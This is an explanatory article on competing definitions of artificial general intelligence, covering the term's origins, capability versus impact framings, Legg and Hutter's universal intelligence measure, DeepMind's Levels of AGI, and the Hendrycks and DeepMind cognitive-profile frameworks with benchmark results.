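# Definitions of AGI: capability thresholds and the diffusion of capability

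## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth and skill across cognitive tasks. There is little agreement on a more precise definition, and in autumn 2026 informed people looking at the same models disagree on whether AGI exists. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, personally believes the company has reached AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, is confident that people can find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that in October Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, estimated that AGI was two to three years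 away.

These people are often applying different definitions. Brockman emphasised Astra's ability to operate a user's computer. Walsh required AI to match all human cognitive capabilities. Hassabis requires the full cognitive range of the brain and original thought. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes his proposed test, which would give an AI only the science known before 1901 and see whether it derives the papers Einstein published in 1905. The three men could agree on all of Astra's scores and still answer differently. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, found that substantial disagreement remains even among people who share a definition and the same data.

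### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about war. Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, wanted a name for machines that could take over from human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. They would rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that otherwise needs a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, or to have any competence the job did not call for. (The Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote this sentence without the words "industrial or military", which makes Gubrud's test sound broader than it was.)

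Hardly anyone noticed this earlier use of "artificial general intelligence", and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the phrase independently. Burnell and colleagues date this to 2001, while Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had asked Legg for the phrase, dates it to "2002 or so". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and needed a title. They had been calling it "Real AI", but he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that this was too provocative, since narrow AI, built for one kind of job, is real AI too. "Strong AI" was also in use, but it implied that all other AI was "weak", and philosophers already used it for a thesis about minds. Goertzel had doubts about Legg's phrase as well, because no real system will ever be totally general.

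The book's own definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, covers systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. It does not compare systems with humans or mention the economy. OpenAI's charter later required AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that the idea of generality has more recently merged with that of superhuman intelligence. Musser points out that the two are independent, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accordingly dates AGI to when machines acquired language, as he did in a 2023 essay with Peter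 Norvig. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, still finds that it lacks a creative spark.

### The choices

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded by asking which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and using what tools. Nobody can apply a definition that leaves these questions open. Suppose an AI system drafts commercial contracts well in tests, but no law firm uses it. Drafting contracts is one task among thousands, so it can't make the system AGI by itself, but the definition still has to settle whether it counts as a task the system does as well as people.

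The first choice is which tasks belong on that list. Clients pay for contract drafting, so it counts towards "most economically valuable work", but the phrase leaves open which work qualifies and how much is "most". Johnson objects that wages, regulation and institutions determine what is economically valuable, so the standard changes with the labour market. Burnell and colleagues start instead from ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. A good contract is decent evidence of problem solving but little evidence of several of the others. The wording of the target can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

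A definition also has to specify which people the system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Our contract drafter easily beats that sample, because most such adults have never drafted a contract. It may only tie with a typical commercial lawyer and lose to the best specialist, who is the comparison in the strictest definition Sarma and colleagues list. The standard can also shift unintentionally. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence as outperforming humans at every task, but in their chapter on definitions they describe it as carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical human. A system could meet the second description and fall far short of the first.

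A definition of AGI can easily leave out reliability, but the required success rate drastically changes how long a task a system can be said to handle. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A law firm that has to pay for a defective clause might require much more than 80%. The same system can therefore be competent at drafting contracts under one threshold and too unreliable to use under another, even though its output is the same.

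A definition of AGI should also cover efficiency, which can be measured in money or in actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can learn to do anything people can learn to do, and learn it just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems with each other or with people), made of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while one run of Astra through the full set of test games cost about $26,000. These figures cover different amounts of play, but Astra was clearly not cheap. Astra was more efficient in actions, using fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels in its better set-up. That baseline was the median among players who finished the level, so people who gave up did not make it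 easier to beat.

A definition of AGI has to settle how much autonomy to require, but a system's autonomy depends partly on its surroundings. An AI that drafts contracts might follow a lawyer's detailed instructions and have every line checked, or it might interview the client, negotiate with the other side and send the final version itself. OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems, and DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* framework rates autonomy on a separate axis. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) object that autonomy depends on what people permit. They argue that no AI, however capable, can do all of a medical researcher's job, because society will not let it run large experiments on patients by itself. Similarly, if professional rules require a lawyer's signature on every contract, further training will not enable the drafting system to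 do the whole job alone.

A definition also has to specify whether it applies to a model, which is the trained network, or to a system, which is the model with its tools, memory and surrounding software, which engineers call the harness. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same benchmark in two harnesses. The standard one, identical for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, as OpenAI designed Astra to work. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to perform well in the standard harness, and now publishes both results.

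Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, since that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate its parts. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, because a model then counts as more intelligent when somebody writes better software around it, even though the model itself has not changed. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory only if the system cannot look the answer up. Narayanan and Kapoor take this further, pointing out that a language model that plays chess badly can download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. A system-level definition counts this as the AI's skill, and likewise our contract drafter may consult a library of precedents. Under a model-level definition, the drafter would have to work without the precedents, and its drafts might be much worse.

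Finally, a definition has to settle whether the evidence is a test result or a change in the world. The drafter already belongs on the list if a test result is enough, but not if the definition requires a change in the world, because no client has signed anything it wrote.

### From capability to impact

The example of the unused drafter shows that "AI can do this" can mean several things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then organisations build the capability into widely used products or workflows. Finally, society begins to show measurable effects, for instance on productivity, labour markets or national security. It is also useful to distinguish a system being on sale from anyone using it, and use by some firms from use by most, which can come much later.

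| Stage | What it means | The contract drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system can do the task under stated conditions | It passes the drafting tests |
| Access | People outside the developer can use the system | Law firms can buy it |
| Deployment | Someone puts it to work in a real setting | A firm sends its drafts to clients |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, in number of users and in depth | Most firms use it and reorganise their work around it |
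| Impact | The world changes measurably | Contracts get cheaper, or firms hire fewer juniors |

Access can come in steps. Fried reported that OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations, planned to extend it to paying customers within days, and kept its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. A dangerous capability can do harm even when very few people have it, which is why Sarma and colleagues want safety measures to respond to capability, while labour and education policy can wait for economic evidence.

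Researchers disagree about how long the later stages take. Electricity is the standard comparison because it is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it has uses in most sectors but pays off only with further inventions and reorganisation. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that sector-wide productivity gains in US manufacturing came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI must take as long, because software reaches users almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect decades, because firms have to develop useful products, train staff and change how they work, and laws and norms have to adjust. The ChatGPT figure does not settle the dispute, because it measures how many people tried a product, while the slow part of electrification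 was reorganising work around the new machines.

Some arguments about dates arise because people are forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, because one is forecasting a capability and the other an impact.

### Behaviour, internal workings and impact

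Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they are based on a system's behaviour in controlled settings, its internal workings, or its impact on the world. They think each of these three kinds has a fatal flaw.

Definitions based on internal workings require, for example, that a system truly understand cause and effect, or plan and reason as people do. Nobody has a good way of observing this. Researchers test behaviour instead, most famously with the Turing test, and then someone builds a system that passes without the internal workings the test was meant to detect. Some complaints that seem to be about internals can still be turned into measurements of behaviour. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. How much experience a system needs before it can do something new can be measured,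 as ARC Prize does by counting moves in a game. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave mechanisms out of their framework and look only at what a system accomplishes. People interested in AI's effects have another reason to set internals aside, because those effects are likely to arrive well before AI is humanlike in every respect.

Most of the current dispute over AGI is between definitions based on behaviour and definitions based on impact. People can test a system against a behavioural definition before it goes into use. But once a benchmark defines the goal, developers work towards the benchmark, and they may produce a system that scores well but doesn't help anyone much. An impact definition avoids this problem because it is based on the effects people care about, but those effects can only be measured after the system is in use. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that impact depends so heavily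 on what people build around a system that nobody can tell on the day of its release whether it is AGI.

The two kinds of definition can be hard to separate, because similar wording can be read as either. Sarma and colleagues adopt a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter and take it to be about measurable task performance. Narayanan and Kapoor read the charter's definition as a description of the state of the world, and say that testing for that in a laboratory is a category error.

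## Definitions by level of performance compared with people

Most capability definitions of AGI compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, instead tried to define a measure of intelligence that applies to any machine and doesn't depend on this comparison. The trouble with their measure helps to show why comparing machines with people is useful.

### Universal intelligence

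Legg and Hutter looked for common features in psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but a good player will notice if they are biased and change the guess. The agent's aim is always to collect reward, but each environment can reward something different, so almost any game, test or job fits the format.

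The formal measure adds up the agent's results across environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. $E$ is the set of all environments $\mu$ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has high complexity. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the total. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

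Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation of what it has seen, a principle known as Occam's razor. IQ tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58. (Simple doesn't mean easy here. A very complex environment might pay the full reward whatever the agent does.)

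*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal has a large effect on an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at 100 bits or below. The "wide range" of environments is therefore much narrower in practice than the formula suggests.

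Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ is not computable. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program does, but some of those never stop running, and there is no general method for telling which. Researchers can approximate the measure, but Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

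A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the choice of a universal Turing machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They were not very worried about this, because switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. But a few bits can change an environment's weight a great deal, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of machine can overturn the ranking of agents.

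In one of their cases, Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward for ever or none. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. If the rewarded first action is doing nothing, an agent that never does anything will score above 0.999 out of 1. More generally, for any agent that a computer can run, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. Another reference machine gives a score near zero to AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal.

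Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but they report that nobody has satisfactorily explained what a natural one would be. Requiring the chosen machine to translate easily into some standard machine does not help, because someone then has to choose the standard. They call the intelligence score "entirely subjective".

Even with a good reference machine, the scale has no threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the measure only as a way of thinking about intelligence as a continuum. Its working definition of AGI is based on comparison with people, and requires median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The report also suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those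 tasks more weight.

### General at which tasks?

Human interest is one of many possible criteria for choosing tasks, and Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that claims about AGI are undefined until someone chooses one. Majumdar treats AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. The distribution matters because any agent that does one task well and another badly will pass a test drawn entirely from the first task and fail a test drawn entirely from the second.

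Majumdar does not think "human-level" solves the problem. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, so there is no fixed human standard. They are also adapted to a fairly narrow range of tasks, and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

Majumdar is right on the central point but overstates how fragile it makes AGI status, claiming that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can remove it. The proof has to move enough weight onto tasks the system fails to push its failure rate above what the definition tolerates. If a definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 1%, roughly a tenth of the tasks would have to change before the system stopped counting as AGI. Majumdar's claim holds only for systems already close to the limit.

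Majumdar claims that no finite record of tests can settle the question for every distribution, and testers will struggle if a system is near the threshold or if their tasks differ from the ones that matter. But when they draw tasks at random from an agreed distribution, they will find a serious weakness quickly. A system that fails on a fifth of tasks would pass fifty in a row about once in 70,000 attempts.

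Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, goes further than Majumdar and denies that general intelligence exists at all. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (Sullivan, December 2025) covered his criticism of the idea. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and AI foundation models are still general because in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answered that the human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, even under idealised conditions, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable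 intelligence*.

Hassabis's argument depends on resources that no actual brain or computer has. It may be a good reason to call an architecture general, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular trained system is AGI. That decision requires a finite range of tasks, and the obvious choice is the tasks people do.

### The Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), written by a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, presents the Levels of AGI framework. The framework rates a system on two scales. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A chess program can therefore be superhuman and still narrow.

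| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
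| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

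"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. To measure how well a system writes English, for example, testers would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. For the Emerging level, they would instead compare the system with an unskilled person.

To earn a level as a general system, an AI has to reach that standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It may do much better on some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

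Morris and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, renaming Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but keeping its threshold at the 99th percentile. The revised table still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", but the date given in the text for this assessment is still September 2023, so the entry does not cover models from 2025 or 2026.

The framework follows six principles, which Morris and colleagues drew from a comparison of nine earlier definitions:

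1. Focus on capabilities, not processes. An AGI does not have to think as people do, or be conscious.
2. Require both generality and performance. Breadth alone, which was enough for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, does not qualify a system. A model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.
3. Include cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. A robot body would make a system more general, but a system without one can still be AGI. This rules out tests such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.
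4. Focus on potential, not deployment. A system that demonstrates the required performance is AGI even if nobody puts it to work.
5. Test on tasks that resemble what people value in real life, even if these are harder to score automatically. Morris and colleagues call this ecological validity.
6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Different definitions can then sit at different levels. Morris and colleagues place Legg's own definition at Competent and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Each level can also have its own list of risks, with mass job displacement likely to arise at Expert and the most extreme dangers at Exceptional and above.

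The framework has a separate scale for autonomy with six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Better performance makes the higher levels possible, but people may still prefer to use a very capable system as a tool.

Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding new tasks, but they left its design to a wider group and did not build a test themselves. Burnell and colleagues present DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework as a further step towards measurement.

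### Potential and deployment

The fourth principle defines AGI by what a system can do, whether or not it is deployed. Suppose two countries have the same AI system, and only one lets it prescribe medicines. The system is equally good at prescribing in both, so if being AGI is a fact about the system, it cannot be AGI in one country and not the other. Laws, public attitudes and ethical concerns can all keep a system out of use, and all of them can change while the system stays the same. Morris and colleagues therefore exclude them from the definition. They would ask whether AI is capable of replacing a certain amount of human labour, not whether it has done so.

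The principle also makes testing safer, because developers can check for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or doing advanced biochemistry, in a sealed-off environment. If the definition of AGI required deployment, nobody could establish that a system qualified until after it had been released.

A system's potential is hard to determine. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert but suspect it was only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work. Some skilled users were selling prompts to the others. No law or social taboo caused this gap. Similarly, the AI contract drafter might do well on test briefs that include every relevant fact, but badly with real clients who forget to mention many of them. A law firm would have little idea which result to expect without trying the drafter on real clients.

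The fifth principle is meant to deal with this by making benchmarks approximate deployed performance rather than idealised performance. But a more realistic test is also closer to deployment, so using one may seem to abandon the fourth principle. A defender can reply that a trial can serve as evidence without making deployment part of the definition. If the contract drafter works with twenty clients under supervision, the results are evidence of what it can do, whether or not any firm later adopts it.

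That seems right wherever a small trial is possible. It is less helpful for tasks such as managing a patient's illness over ten years, where we would learn much only from long use. If the law forbids such use, the fair conclusion is that nobody knows whether the system can do the task, and the fourth principle does not justify assuming that it can.

### What "most" decides

A system might perform at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of cognitive tasks and at the 20th percentile on the other 40%. If "most tasks" means more than half, this system is an Expert AGI, because it exceeds the 90th percentile on 60% of them. If "most" means at least 90%, it is only Emerging, the level below Competent, since someone at the 20th percentile of skilled adults is presumably still better than an unskilled person.

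The system is Expert if the cut-off for "most" is 60% or lower, and Emerging if it is higher. No cut-off makes it Competent, so moving the cut-off by one percentage point can change its rating by two levels.

Morris and colleagues do not settle which meaning is correct. They write that a system passing "the majority" of a future benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality, which suggests a rating of Expert. But they leave the exact percentage as an open research question and expect it to be "very high" and probably short of 100%, which suggests a rating of Emerging. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level. Read strictly, this test would disqualify almost any system.

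The 60% also depends on how the testers divide up the tasks. Suppose the list has 100 tasks, 60 of which the system does well. If the testers merge the 40 weak tasks into 20 broader ones, the same system does well on 60 out of 80, or 75%. This is an ordinary case of Majumdar's objection, and a precise definition of "most" would not remove it.

### Which people

The verdict can change just as much if the comparison is with average adults, as it did for the contract drafter. If 5% of adults can program, a system at the 20th percentile of programmers outperforms the 95% who cannot program and a fifth of those who can, which puts it at the 96th percentile of all adults.

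The table below shows this calculation for the same imaginary system, assuming that anyone with a skill outperforms anyone without it and, for simplicity, that every task on the list is equally specialised.

| Share of adults with each skill | The system's strong tasks, among all adults | Its weak tasks, among all adults | Level if "most" is over half | Level if "most" is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
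| 100% (same as comparing with skilled adults) | 95th percentile | 20th percentile | Expert | Emerging |
| 50% | 97.5th percentile | 60th percentile | Expert | Competent |
| 5% | 99.75th percentile | 96th percentile | Exceptional | Expert |

A real list would mix everyday skills with specialised ones. Switching the comparison to average adults will hardly help a system that is weak at following a conversation, because nearly all adults can do that, but it will make weaknesses in tax law and organic chemistry almost disappear.

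Comparison with people who have a skill is easily confused with comparison with people in general. Morris and colleagues justify DALL-E 2's Expert rating by saying that its pictures are better than most people can draw, although their own definition calls for a comparison with people who can draw. Genewein and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Legg) with the Morris paper, equate their AGI with "Competent AGI" in the Levels framework, but describe it as the median performance of today's humans. The median adult cannot program at all, so almost any working program would meet that standard.

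The choice between these groups depends on what the definition is for. An employer deciding whether to replace a programmer wants to know how the system compares with programmers. Average adults are a better comparison for someone who wants to know whether a machine has the breadth of an ordinary mind, but then the list should be weighted towards things that ordinary people do.

The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether those tools can include AI. They suggest that a self-driving car should probably be compared with drivers who have modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. But if people can use the latest models, every improvement in AI will raise the standard the next system must meet. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a "moving target", and point out that in the extreme case people could match a superintelligence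 at any task by first building one. They fix the standard for AGI at the level of today's individuals. For superintelligence, they use a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with only the technology of 2010.

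## Definitions by cognitive profile and by ability to learn

A definition that compares machines with people across a list of tasks has to justify the list. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them. Some AI researchers now use their findings to give an AI system a cognitive profile, a set of scores on separate mental abilities, each compared with people's. François Chollet, who devised the original ARC puzzles, holds that such scores measure skill, not intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

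### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one standard version of the theory, including smell, touch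 and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Their definition has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that earns all 100 counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
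| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
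| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities, most of which have a pass mark. Common sense, for example, is worth two points, and a system gets both or neither. To get them, it has to score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and above 80% on another about everyday morality, without searching the internet. Science is also worth two points. A system earns one for getting the top mark in the US Advanced Placement exams for physics, chemistry or biology, and the other for doing the same in a second of these subjects. A third subject adds nothing, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for an educated person's knowledge,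 not a polymath's. Every domain is capped in this way, so superhuman strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. A system that discovers new theorems gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that is merely good at school and early university problems.

The framework is a specification, not a dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient. They expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available, and to rephrase questions in case the system has memorised the answers. They accept that graders may arrive at different totals. They also admit that 100% describes someone who has mastered every domain, a much higher standard than having a university degree.

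GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of these points came from processing images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all: four in visual processing, six in auditory processing and two in working memory. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. GPT-5 gained nothing in long-term memory or speed.

These scores are a baseline from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 when it runs as an agent, especially on memory, but this is his judgement, not a test result. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly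 release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps. On part of a spatial reasoning test, OpenAI's models had improved from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%. But Khoja and Hiscott thought long-term memory would take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

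That forecast depends partly on what counts as memory. Engineers compensate for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a long record of everything that has happened so far, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long records are expensive and stop working when a task takes weeks, and that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning. However, their own tests measure only behaviour, such as applying a user's preferences unprompted over time, so an AI contract drafter that kept good notes on each client might pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that their definition also does not state whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. The audit rates the definition highly on breadth because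 the ten domains come from existing theory and a system cannot pass by excelling at a few favourable ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". They measure general cognitive abilities and leave out specialised know-how that employers pay for. They use a different term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A narrow system that can design a pathogen or attack a power grid could arrive well before AGI. A score of 100% would therefore not be enough for an employer to decide whether to buy the system or for a government to judge whether it is dangerous.

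### DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that existing AGI benchmarks, including the test battery from Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks's team set pass marks but did not give the whole battery to a sample of well-educated adults to see how many would pass.

DeepMind's framework has eight basic faculties:

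- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching approach

Burnell and colleagues treat problem solving and social cognition as composite faculties, which draw on several of the others. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics make up 30% of the Hendrycks score, but none of them is a separate faculty in this framework. Speed is not a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, so Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately across all the tasks. Under the Hendrycks scheme, faster chips could raise a model's AGI score.

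Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks, each designed to test a particular faculty. The tasks are held out (kept private) so the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, and no overall score.

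Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical systems. A system below the human median in any faculty will probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median in all ten faculties will probably do well in many settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures everything people can do. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they are cautious about practical conclusions, and they insist that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work.

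Many of the necessary tests did not exist. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes. They asked for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the prize for executive functions. Such tests can be used in the first stage, but a full profile of a model also requires tests of all the other faculties and data from the human sample.

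DeepMind's next test on Kaggle measured reliability instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced a set of 544 simple questions on 24 November. The questions come in 136 families of four similar items. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.6% when a family counted only if the model got all four items right across repeated attempts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%.

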